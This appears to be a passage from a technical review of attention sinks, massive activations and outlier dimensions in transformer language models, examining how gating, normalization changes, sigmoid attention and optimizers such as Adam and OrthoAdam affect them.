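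Another of their experiments is harder to explain as general damage. They put a false statement before each question. For instance, one prompt said that New York is now a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether New York is still in the United States. The intact models were right about half the time, and the disrupted ones did clearly better. Jin and colleagues think the disrupted models answered from facts learned in training instead of from the false context.

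That specific prediction came true, but anything that weakens attention to earlier text could produce the same result, because the false statement comes before the question. The massive values may be needed to direct attention without containing what the prompt said.

The massive values could also be part of the sink mechanism. A coordinate with the same value in every key adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, apart from small effects of position, and a shift shared by all scores doesn't change the softmax output. The massive values can therefore affect attention only where keys differ, and one obvious difference is between the sink's key and the others. If the values are part of the sink mechanism, replacing them would disturb the threshold that keeps heads off. Measuring attention to the first token before and after the intervention would test this.

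### Weakening the sink and removing it

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (May 2026) claims that attention sinks "encode beneficial signals" but become harmful when they are too rigid. The evidence is an intervention on the first token of Qwen3-4B. The experimenters took that token's input to attention and zeroed the coordinates with the largest RMSNorm scale factors, starting at the layer where massive activations appear.

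The fine-tuned model averaged 64.43 on five tests of knowledge and reasoning. Masking 10% of the coordinates raised the average to 64.91, and masking 70% gave 64.63. Masking all of them reduced it to 37.89, with four of the five scores close to chance. But fine-tuning the model with all of them masked brought the average back up to 62.24.

This recovery suggests that the sink carries little content. Qwen3's key and value projections have no bias terms, so full masking gives the first token a key and a value of zero. Every head in those layers can then attend to a token with logit 0 and no content, which is the imaginary token in Miller's modified softmax. The model fails before fine-tuning because its queries were trained with a different key, but afterward it performs almost as well with the zeroed token as with the original.

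It is less certain that weakening the sink helps. Most gains are below one point, and in Llama-3.1-8B the same kind of masking, without retraining, slightly lowered all five scores. The exception to the small gains is XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its score rose from 66.22 to 79.78 under full masking, though the experimenters masked only one layer for this test. One would expect disturbing a control signal to change how readily a model refuses, but nobody has traced the effect.

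The effect also depends on which coordinates are masked. Masking those with the largest *activations* reduced accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, from 80.30% to 49.24%, and random masking reduced it to 56.02%. Masking by scale factor gave 81.03%. A simple explanation is that masking by scale factor spared the few coordinates with massive activations, while random masking sometimes removed them. In that case the experiment mainly removed other parts of the first token, and the "beneficial signals" are probably the massive activations, which are nearly constant. Fixing the token's entire state at its average would show whether anything else in it matters.

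Sinks that appear later in a text more plausibly carry content. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes an attention head with two sinks whose positions depend on the text. Tokens that attend to the same sink have similar vectors added to their hidden states, and these vectors differ between the two sinks. The two groups of tokens remain distinct in deeper layers. Later layers could therefore use the added vectors as tags to identify which tokens belong together, but the grouping alone doesn't show that they do. Swapping the vectors between the groups would test this.

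### What would demonstrate content

To test whether an outlier dimension in GPT-2 represents sentiment, we would first run the threshold test on the pre-trained model. If one coordinate already separates positive from negative reviews, fine-tuning didn't create the information. We would also need to measure how well a simple rule based on the words themselves does, because a deterministic model's activations contain no information that was absent from its input (*Before the Choice*, 2026).

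The outlier also needs a matched control, such as another coordinate in the same layer with a similar mean and variance, tested with the same number of thresholds relative to its spread. If no other coordinate is large enough, a random combination of coordinates can be rescaled to match. The positive and negative reviews should contain equally common words, so that an outlier that tracks only word frequency can't tell them apart. Repeating the search with randomly assigned labels would show how much accuracy comes from trying hundreds of rules.

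Finally, we would edit the coordinate and see how the answer changes. For a positive review, we would lower $x_\rho$ by $2\Delta$, the distance between the two class averages, which keeps it within its normal range. The edit must leave unrelated information intact, as must the removals of information that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reviews. If the coordinate represents sentiment, the model should now treat the review as negative while still getting its grammar and subject right, and an equally large edit to the control should have much less effect. If the model instead becomes less certain about both positive and negative reviews, the coordinate is a control signal.

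## Retraining with a different architecture: which outliers disappear and at what cost

Ablation and probing examine a model with a fixed architecture. Another approach is to change the architecture, retrain the model and see which outliers still form.

Suppose we fit a regression without an intercept, and one of the input columns is nearly constant. The coefficient on that column will serve as the intercept. If we add a proper intercept and refit, the coefficient can shrink to nearly zero while the predictions stay as good as before. The coefficient was necessary only because the original regression had no intercept.

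When an outlier disappears after a transformer is retrained with a different architecture, a new component may have taken over its function. In that case the outlier was useful, but the model's reliance on it depended on the original design. If nothing takes over and the model performs as well as before, the outlier may have been a by-product, or the new design may have removed the need for its function. Performance alone can't distinguish these cases, so we have to examine what the new component does.

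### Explicit attention biases

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in GPT-2 an extra key $k'$ and value $v'$, which are learned parameters and belong to no token. Leaving out a scaling factor, the head's output for a token with query $q$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{q\cdot k'}\,v' + \sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i}\,v_i}{e^{q\cdot k'} + \sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i}}$$

They trained this model on about two billion tokens, alongside a standard GPT-2 and one with a learned sink token in front of every text. All three reached the same validation score of 3.04. (The paper calls this perplexity, but it must be the average loss, which would make the perplexity about 21.)

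The standard model and the one with a sink token both developed massive activations. The model with explicit biases did not, and most of its attention went to the extra key, even in the first layer. Since the extra key served the same function, this is good evidence that the massive activations in GPT-2 were useful but depended on the model's design.

Three other ways of adding a bias failed to remove the massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues don't explain why, but each lacks something that the full version has:

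- Setting $k'$ and $v'$ to zero gives Miller's modified softmax. The head can put attention on the extra slot, but the slot's logit is 0 for every query, and it can't contribute a constant to the output.
- Adding a learned number to each attention score, based only on the positions of the two tokens, can direct attention to the first token. That token still contributes its own value vector, though.
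- Adding a constant vector to the head's output supplies a bias, but the weights on the real tokens still have to sum to one.

The full version provides a slot whose logit depends on the query and whose value is the same in every text. A spike token also has these two properties, which may be why only the full version replaced it.

Adding explicit biases doesn't remove the large activations in every model. Owen and colleagues reproduced the effect in a GPT-2 trained on 50 billion tokens, but not in a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model trained on 100 billion tokens. The Llama-style model's largest activation was 1,416 without the biases and 1,512 with them. With the biases, attention went to the extra key in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the start token. Both models always had a start token in training, so its presence can't explain the difference.

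The outliers did shrink relative to the median activation, which rose from 0.8 to 3.1. The largest went from about 1,770 times the median to about 490 times. If the largest and median values come from the same layer, the model with explicit biases no longer meets the usual definition of massive activations, even though its largest value didn't shrink.

A failed replacement is hard to interpret. The massive activations in the Llama-style model may do something that the extra key and value cannot, or the extra key and value might have worked but the model learned to use the start token anyway.

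### Changing the normalization and the feed-forward blocks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues made a wider set of changes to a larger model. They trained a Llama-style baseline with seven billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They changed one part of the design at a time and measured perplexity, the largest activation and the sink ratio. Their sink ratio is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

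| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Feed-forward blocks with GELU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
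| Attention blocks in place of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

In LLaMA2-7B, an early feed-forward block creates spikes by multiplying two linear functions of its input. A GELU block, the kind in the original GPT-2, contains no such product, yet the model with GELU blocks developed nearly as large a spike. Even the models with linear blocks or attention blocks built up large values, though more gradually and over several layers. Training can therefore produce spikes in several ways. This may be because large, nearly constant values are useful to the model, or because something all four models share, such as the optimizer, causes them.

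#### Sandwich normalization

Sandwich normalization rescales a block's output as well as its input:

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))\big)$$

With 4,096 coordinates, RMSNorm's output has length 64, so no block can add more than 64 to any coordinate. Reaching 520 would take at least nine blocks. This limit holds only without learned scale factors, which real models usually have.

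Owen and colleagues point out that several Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 models normalize both before and after each block, an arrangement called sandwich normalization, and that their largest activations keep growing from layer to layer. In Gemma-3, some exceed 65,504, the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold. The normalization of the block's output produced these excessive values. So although sandwich normalization reduced the spikes in one 7B model, it doesn't prevent them in general.

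It is also unclear whether a spike of 520 is too small to do its job. Suppose the other coordinates are near 0.2, as in LLaMA2-7B, so that together they have a length of 12.8. Two tokens that share a spike of 520 but have nothing else in common would then have a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{520^2}{520^2+12.8^2} \approx 0.9994$$

After normalization they would still be nearly identical, and the sink could get a stable key from them. Even a spike of 92 would give a cosine of 0.98. The sandwich models might still use the same mechanism with smaller spikes. To rule this out, we would need the size of the ordinary activations, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues report only the largest.

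The calculation also suggests that part of a spike's size could be a by-product. If a spike of 520 is enough to make the key nearly constant, increasing it to 3,818 adds very little.

The sandwich variant with a largest activation of 92 normalizes the input only for queries and keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues take this result to confirm that spikes exist mainly to influence queries and keys. But a spike in this variant would also reach the values and the feed-forward blocks at full size, where it could do harm, and that would be another reason for spikes not to form.

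#### DynamicTanh

DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that treats each coordinate separately:

$$x_j \;\mapsto\; \gamma_j \tanh(\alpha x_j) + \beta_j$$

where $\alpha$, $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are learned. Unlike under RMSNorm, a spike has no effect on a token's other coordinates, since the function never divides by the length of the whole vector. A spike can no longer hide a token's content, and the 7B model with DynamicTanh had hardly any spikes.

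It still had sinks, more than the baseline did. Owen and colleagues also tried DynamicTanh in their 1B model, where the largest activation fell to 47 against a median of 1.8. Attention still concentrated on a few tokens, but less than before. A single value of 47 can't dominate a hidden state with 2,048 coordinates of about the median size. The DynamicTanh results are therefore better evidence than the sandwich results that sinks can form without spikes.

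Owen and colleagues argue that the result challenges the idea that normalization makes sink tokens distinctive. The two studies are easier to reconcile if we separate the spike from the sink. Normalization seems to explain why a model uses spikes to create a sink, but a model without normalization can create a sink in another way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call these other ways only "alternative strategies". One possible explanation is that a start token shared by every text has the same key and value each time, even without a spike. That can't be the whole explanation, because Owen and colleagues still found concentrated attention when they left the start token out.

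### Why only an input-dependent gate replaces the sink

The gating experiments identify the sink's job most precisely. A gate multiplies a head's output $y$ by numbers between 0 and 1. In the version that depends on the input, the gate reads the current token's hidden state $x$:

$$y' = y \odot \sigma(W x)$$

where $W$ is learned and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function from earlier. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models with several kinds of gate.

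| What the gate depends on | How many gates | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate (baseline) | None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current hidden state | One per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current hidden state | One per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current hidden state | One shared by all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (a learned constant) | One per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
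| Nothing (a learned constant) | One per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Position in the text | Not specified | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| The token's initial embedding | Not specified | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

A constant gate is a particularly useful control because it adds parameters but no new ability. It multiplies each channel of a head's output by a fixed number, and the next step multiplies that output by a weight matrix. We could fold the fixed numbers into the matrix without changing what the network computes. With this gate, the sink ratio barely changed.

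The gate that depends on position can take different values at the tenth token and the hundredth, but it has no information about whether the head has anything to add there. The gate that depends on the token's embedding can take different values for "the" and an apostrophe but has no information about the surrounding text, and it removed about a third of the sinks. Nearly all of them disappeared only when the gate could use the current hidden state, which by the middle layers includes information from earlier tokens. For example, a comma's embedding can't determine whether the LLaMA2-7B head that is dormant on Wikipedia and active on code should be on, because the same comma can occur in both.

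Sharing one gate among all heads left a sink ratio of 31.2%, probably because different heads need to be off at different times. Extra capacity can't explain why separate gates work better, because they add only about four million parameters (4,096 coordinates × 32 heads × 32 layers) to a model with seven billion.

These results support the view that a sink's attention weight is a control signal. An input-dependent gate removes sinks while a constant gate leaves them almost untouched, which we wouldn't expect if sinks were by-products with no function. The results also suggest that supplying a constant is not the sink's main function, because the input-dependent gate has no additive constant and replaces a quantity that varies from token to token.

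However, the gate and the sink don't compute exactly the same thing. A sink lets a head's output through when some token in the text matches the query well enough. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that a learned number $b$ in the softmax denominator acts as the same kind of gate. This number takes the place of the sink's logit and is the same for every query.

An explicit gate $\sigma(Wx)$ depends only on the current token's hidden state, so it opens or closes without comparing the query with any keys. Since the gate replaced almost all the sinks without raising perplexity, the hidden state seems to be enough for most heads, or else the rest of the network adapted to the missing comparison.

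The table also shows that a halved spike is weak evidence that a design has replaced the spike's function. A constant gate halved the largest activation, though it can't change what the network is able to compute. Training the baseline on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion also halved it, to 1,848, while raising the sink ratio to 63.3%. Two of the gated models had almost the same sink ratio, 31.1% and 31.2%, but their largest activations were 1,966 and 316.

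### Smaller heads have fewer sinks

Shrinking the attention heads makes the sink harder to form without providing a substitute for it. A head's queries and keys are vectors with $d_{\text{head}}$ coordinates, 128 in the baseline. To maintain a sink, the head needs a direction along which most queries match the sink's key but not the keys of ordinary tokens. Reserving one direction uses less than 1% of a head with 128 dimensions but 12.5% of a head with 8.

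Sun, Canziani and colleagues first shrank the heads while keeping 32 of them per layer. The sink ratio fell from 46.0% at 128 dimensions to 27.9% at 32 and 4.1% at 8, while perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.3. These models also had much less attention capacity overall, which could account for the worse predictions. In a second series, they kept the total number of dimensions fixed:

| Dimensions per head | Heads per layer | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Sink heads per layer (calculated) | Largest activation |
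|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 56 | 1,205 |
| 16 | 256 | 10.4 | 30.8% | 79 | 1,750 |
| 32 | 128 | 10.3 | 41.1% | 53 | 1,916 |
| 64 | 64 | 10.2 | 44.1% | 28 | 2,523 |
| 128 | 32 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 15 | 3,818 |
| 256 | 16 | 10.1 | 52.1% | 8 | 3,429 |

The share of heads with a sink still rises with head size, which supports the geometric explanation. But models with small heads have a greater total number of heads with a sink, because they have so many more heads.

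Sinks became less common as perplexity got worse, but this doesn't prove that losing them caused the damage. Small heads also have less room to distinguish ordinary tokens, which would hurt predictions even in a model that didn't need sinks. Adding input-dependent gates to the models with 8-dimensional heads could separate the two effects. If the lack of sinks was responsible, the gates should help these models more than they help the baseline.

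### Attention weights that need not sum to one

Other designs remove the constraint that makes a sink useful. Sigmoid attention gives a token with score $z_i$ the weight $\sigma(z_i)$, regardless of the other tokens' scores, so all the weights can be small at once, as in Miller's modified softmax.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters outside the embeddings, on five billion tokens. Replacing softmax with sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with a sink on the first token from 18.18% to 0.44%, and the validation loss from 3.73 to 3.70. They had to use a proxy for the usual sink measure because sigmoid weights don't sum to one. Sinks also didn't appear in sigmoid models with up to one billion parameters.

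When attention weights aren't normalized, nothing has to replace the sink. A head can turn off by giving every token a low score, so no leftover attention has to go to a sink token. The lack of a replacement therefore doesn't show that the sink was a by-product. This fits Ran-Milo's comparison of softmax and ReLU heads, from which he concludes that sinks come from normalizing the weights and are not a by-product of the task or of training. His conclusion is best supported for the task he studied, but Gu and colleagues found the same contrast in models of real text.

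Replacing softmax attention with sigmoid attention can lower a model's test scores, depending on how the model encodes token positions. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) compares language models with one billion parameters on nine tests. With ALiBi, which penalizes attention to distant tokens, sigmoid attention averaged 49.5 and softmax 49.4. With RoPE, the rotary encoding that Llama models use, sigmoid attention averaged 48.3 and softmax 50.6.

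The sigmoid models in that comparison had an extra bias in their attention scores. Without it, the average with RoPE fell to 46.0, and the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, was 11.7, compared with 21.1 for softmax. The bias makes sense because sigmoid attention removes the need for a sink, but a head still needs some way to be mostly off by default. At a score of 0, a sigmoid gives every token a weight of 0.5, and in a text of 2,048 tokens those weights would add up to 1,024.

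### Gates in larger and deployed models

The 7B experiments used gates that Alibaba's Qwen team had already tested at a larger scale. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 designs. Their larger models had 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for any token, and their smaller ones had 1.7 billion. In the models whose attention they plotted, a gate on the heads' output reduced the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In one layer, that share fell from 83% to 4%.

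Unlike the 7B model, the 15-billion-parameter model clearly improved. These are the results for models trained on 400 billion tokens:

| Design | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| Four more expert blocks | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.84 |
| Gate per channel, after attention | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.82 |
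| Gate per head, after attention | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate on the keys | 25 million | 6.016 | 59.18 |

The per-channel gate did much better than extra heads with the same number of parameters, and the per-head gate achieved almost 90% of the per-channel gate's improvement with less than 1% of the parameters. So the gain doesn't come from making the model bigger. The gain was much smaller in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, where perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130. For that comparison, Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep both models the same size.

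The paper gives two reasons for the improvement. The first is that the gate adds a nonlinear step between a head's value and output matrices. An ordinary head multiplies the hidden states by its value matrix, averages the results using the attention weights, and multiplies that average by the output matrix, so the two matrices act as one matrix of limited rank. The second is that most gate values are close to zero, so the gate can turn off much of a head's output depending on the query. These mostly closed gates also take over the role of the sink.

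The gate also makes training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model without gates ended with a perplexity of 9.195, while the gated model reached 7.325. In a longer run at the same rate, the model without gates failed to train. The gated models also did better on texts longer than those in training, with a gain of over ten points on the long-context test RULER.

These benefits complicate the substitution argument because the gate does more than replace the sink. If losing the sink hurts a model a little and the extra nonlinearity helps it a little more, perplexity would improve, and we might wrongly conclude that the sink had been useless or harmful. A good comparison would add the same kind of nonlinearity without letting it vary the strength of whole heads.

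Qiu and colleagues state that the open-weight Qwen3-Next models use the version of the gate that acts on the output of attention. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, instead add a learned number for each head to the softmax denominator, like the $b$ in the proof above. A model with such a term can still have low attention on every real token, but an analyst who looks only at the first token would miss this. This makes sink counts hard to compare across current models unless we also measure what their gates and extra softmax terms do.

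### Are massive activations and sinks necessary?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations and sinks can each be suppressed without making the model worse at predicting text. They call the overlap between the two functionally unnecessary, but they don't claim that both lack a function. In a lay summary for the ICML version of the paper, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, they compare massive activations to "hidden global settings" and say that sinks help with local sentence structure.

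The evidence suggests that transformers in general don't need any particular sink or spike, but it doesn't show that a given trained model could do without them. When a model is trained with a gate, all its other weights can adjust to the gate during training. LLaMA2-7B was trained without one, and zeroing its four massive activations ruins its predictions.

The case that sinks serve a function is strong because we know which property a replacement must have. The case is weaker for massive activations. DynamicTanh removed them without adding a component that clearly replaced their function, so they might be by-products in some models. But it also removed the normalization that gives a spike its effect, so we would expect to see no replacement even if the spikes had served a function.

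The evidence that outliers can be removed without hurting performance is also thin. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much the sink ratio or perplexity would vary between two models of the same design. They also round perplexity to one decimal place, so a reported change from 10.1 to 10.0 could correspond to a difference in loss of anywhere from almost 0 to 0.02. This is tiny compared with the increase of about 7.1 from zeroing massive activations in LLaMA2-13B, but it may matter when comparing two good designs.

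The length of training is uncertain too. The paper's main text gives 100 billion tokens, while its appendix lists 5,000 steps of two million tokens, or 10 billion in total. Even 100 billion is far fewer than the original Llama models were trained on, and the baseline's sink ratio was still rising when training ended. A drawback or benefit that appears only late in training would be missing from these results.

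Perplexity can also hide losses on particular tasks. In the GPT-2 that Owen and colleagues trained with explicit attention biases, scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, were lower throughout training. They then tested several changes in their 1B Llama-style model, including Target Variance Rescaling, which controls the spread of the weights during training:

| Design | Largest activation | Average accuracy on seven tests |
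|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,416 | 50.3 |
| Explicit attention biases | 1,512 | 49.6 |
| DynamicTanh | 47 | 49.9 |
| Weight rescaling | 235 | 52.5 |
| Weight rescaling and explicit biases | 158 | 52.0 |
| Weight rescaling and DynamicTanh | 45 | 50.3 |

Owen and colleagues emphasize that the combination of rescaling and DynamicTanh matches the baseline. But rescaling alone scores 52.5, and adding DynamicTanh lowers that by 2.2 points. So whether removing massive activations appears to hurt performance depends on which model we compare with. The comparison is imperfect because the DynamicTanh models started from weights with a larger spread, and each result comes from a single run. Still, the drop is a reason to doubt that removing massive activations never hurts performance.

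Ablating parts of the retrained models could make the substitution argument much stronger. In a gated model, we could fix each gate at its average value and measure the loss. If predictions get much worse, the model still relies on a varying signal to control its heads, and the gate now provides it instead of the sink. If they don't, the sink's disappearance would need another explanation, such as the gate's effect on training. In GPT-2 with explicit biases, we could delete the extra key and value, which should do about as much damage as deleting the massive activations from a model that relies on them.

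## Retraining with a different optimizer: which outliers come from Adam and weight decay

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Changing it leaves the architecture and loss function the same, but it can change which outliers form, because many sets of weights reach the same loss and the optimizer determines which of them training finds. Changing the optimizer adds no component that could take over an outlier's function, but the network may still perform that function in a form that no longer looks like an outlier.

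### The loss has no preferred axes

Each block reads from the residual stream through some matrices and writes to it through others. Suppose we rotate every hidden state $h$ by the same matrix $R$, multiply every writing matrix by $R$, and multiply every reading matrix $W$ by the inverse rotation, $R^\top$. A block then receives

$$(W R^\top)(R h) = W h$$

which is what it received before. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so RMSNorm with a single scale factor also works as before. The rotated network makes the same predictions on every text, and the sum of its squared weights is the same. Neither the loss nor a penalty on that sum can favor one version over the other.

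LLaMA2-7B has a separate scale factor for each coordinate, but we can absorb these factors into the next matrices and then rotate the hidden states. Its spike token has a hidden state of length about 2,968. After a typical random rotation, the median activation of that token would be about 31 and the largest about 170, so none would count as massive. Normalization would still weaken the token's own content 230-fold, and every head would still get a constant key. The sink mechanism therefore needs a long vector in a fixed direction, whether that vector lies along coordinates 1415 and 2533 or spreads over all 4,096.

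In real models the vector does lie along a few coordinates, so researchers say that the residual stream has a privileged basis. The loss can't explain this, so the cause must be something else about training.

### Adam's dependence on axes

Plain gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ of its gradient and $v$ of its squared gradient, and changes the weight by

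$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose two weights have the gradient (100, 1). At the first step, $m$ equals the gradient and $v$ its square, so Adam changes both weights by $-\eta$. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (71.4, 70.0), and Adam again moves by $-\eta$ along each axis. In terms of the original weights, that step is $(-1.41\eta,\ 0)$, so the second weight doesn't change. Gradient descent takes the step $-\eta\,(100, 1)$ with either set of axes.

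The example shows that Adam can break the symmetry between axes, but not that it should produce spikes. If every weight moves by about $\eta$ per step, the norm of a vector of $d$ weights grows $\sqrt d$ times faster when all its entries grow together than when only one does, which would seem to favor spreading the norm across entries. The evidence that Adam causes outliers therefore comes mainly from experiments.

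Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ran the first of these experiments at Anthropic, on a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They measured how strongly hidden states align with the coordinate axes using kurtosis, the fourth moment of a vector's coordinates divided by the square of their variance. Kurtosis is about 3 for a vector pointing in a random direction and close to the number of coordinates for a vector with one dominant coordinate. The model's hidden states had a kurtosis far above 3, which dropped almost exactly to 3 when they were randomly rotated.

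They then tested two explanations other than Adam. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred axes did not remove the outliers and, if anything, made them more extreme. To see whether rounding errors favor certain axes, they rotated all the matrices of the trained model. The loss was 3.02 before the rotation and changed by less than it does between two training runs with different random seeds.

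In their most informative experiment, they put fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks during training. With one rotation shared by all blocks, the kurtosis in the residual stream was 3, but the outliers reappeared inside the blocks, in the coordinates in which the weights are stored and Adam does its division. With a different rotation for each read and write, the outliers almost vanished inside the blocks too. Both models performed as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer doesn't need outliers that line up with coordinates.

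Elhage and colleagues only tentatively attributed the privileged basis to Adam, because they hadn't trained a model without it. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a 12-million-parameter model had no privileged basis when trained on simple stories with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam.

### Running Adam along rotated axes

SGD is usually too slow for training language models. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, designed an optimizer called OrthoAdam that keeps Adam's division but does it along other axes. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation $Q$, computes Adam's step from the result and rotates the step back:

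$$\text{step} = Q^\top\,\mathrm{Adam}(Q g)$$

The optimizer comparison used a GPT-2 with 130 million parameters. All the models in it had Miller's modified softmax and an RMSNorm with a single scale factor.

| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
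| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

RMSProp divides the gradient by $\sqrt v$ without averaging it, while SGD with momentum only averages it. The outliers are large only when the optimizer divides along the original axes. Poor training can't explain their absence under SGD with momentum, since that model had the lowest perplexity, though it took eight times as many steps as the Adam model.

OrthoAdam worked this well only in combination with the other two changes. When Kaul and colleagues put back a separate scale factor for each coordinate, the kurtosis was 380.9 with OrthoAdam, higher than the 230.4 with Adam. These factors give the network itself preferred axes. Perhaps either the scale factors or Adam alone is enough to align outliers with coordinates. That would explain why Elhage and colleagues saw no improvement when they removed only the scale factors, and why OrthoAdam failed here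 with the scale factors still in place.

A longer experiment with the same kind of model, again with a single scale factor, varied the softmax and the optimizer separately. Perplexity stayed between 22.7 and 23.1. The activations and kurtosis are averages over layers.

| Softmax | Optimizer | Largest activation, first token | Largest activation, other tokens | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Cases where the first token gets the most attention |
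|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 7,018 | 1,015 | 514.9 | 141.5 | 52.7% |
| Modified | Adam | 1,134 | 968 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 2.4% |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 4,285 | 433 | 446.4 | 20.2 | 42.4% |
| Modified | OrthoAdam | 318 | 262 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 1.9% |

Changing only the softmax mainly affected the first token. Changing only the optimizer, to OrthoAdam, mainly affected the other tokens, and the first token kept its massive activations and still acted as an attention sink. The first token's massive activations are therefore distinct from the outlier dimensions that run through the whole text, which depend heavily on Adam.

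The modified softmax alone cut the largest activation at the first token by 84%, so Kaul and colleagues' conclusion that first-token attention and outliers are unrelated goes too far for that token. It fits the other tokens better.

The third row's kurtosis of 446 is also hard to explain with the symmetry argument. It means that the first token's spike still lies along very few coordinates, although neither the network nor the optimizer should now prefer any. The implementation may be part of the reason. The published algorithm multiplies a parameter's whole gradient by one rotation matrix, which for a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix would have more than five trillion entries. The actual code must therefore rotate something smaller, and may leave some axes in place.

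In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone barely changed the kurtosis on tokens after the first, which was 170.0 with Adam and 169.5 with OrthoAdam. It fell to 6.9 only when OrthoAdam was combined with the modified softmax. At 1.4 billion parameters, Kaul and colleagues tested the two changes only together, which reduced the first token's largest activation from 56,798 to 182. We can't tell how much of that reduction came from the optimizer.

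### Optimizers that adapt to directions

OrthoAdam picks its rotation at random, but other optimizers compute one from the gradients. SOAP, for example, finds the main directions of recent gradients, applies AdamW along them and rotates the result back. (AdamW is the version of Adam used for most language models.) In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter model with AdamW and with SOAP. Switching to SOAP reduced the model's kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and its perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80.

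These kurtosis values aren't comparable with the earlier ones. He et al. first compute the root-mean-square size of each coordinate over all tokens, then the kurtosis of those sizes, so a model whose coordinates are all equally large scores 1. Averaging over 512 tokens shrinks a value that occurs only on the first token to about 1/23 of its size. This makes the measure less sensitive to massive activations than a separate measurement of the first token would be.

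Making Adam adapt less strongly to each weight also reduced the outliers. Raising $\epsilon$ does this by making Adam behave more like plain gradient descent, mainly for weights with small gradients. In a seven-billion-parameter model, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ lowered peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but training became much slower. In the 125-million-parameter model, the same change lowered kurtosis only from 61.4 to 43.6. A lower learning rate also reduced the outliers, sometimes without worsening the loss.

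An identity from the same paper helps to separate the optimizer's contribution from the rest. Put the hidden states of $n$ tokens into a matrix $X$ with $d$ columns, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Let $F = X^\top X$, which compares coordinates with each other, and $T = XX^\top$, which compares tokens. Then

$$n^2 d\cdot \mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j} F_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} T_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

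The right-hand side grows when tokens become more alike, and rotating the hidden states doesn't change it. The left-hand side must then grow too, either because a few coordinates become large or because many coordinates become correlated. Suppose there are only two coordinates and all tokens are identical. If every token is $(\sqrt2, 0)$, the two terms on the left are $4n^2$ and 0. If every token is $(1,1)$, they are $2n^2$ and $2n^2$. A sink shared by every text raises the total because it makes tokens more alike. The optimizer can affect how the total is split between the two terms.

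He et al. say that this isn't a full explanation, because correlations could always absorb the increase and leave kurtosis low. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) applies the identity to image-compression networks and argues that Adam puts more of the total into kurtosis than SOAP does. Its proof compares how fast kurtosis can grow under the two optimizers in a single small update, so it doesn't predict the outcome of a whole training run.

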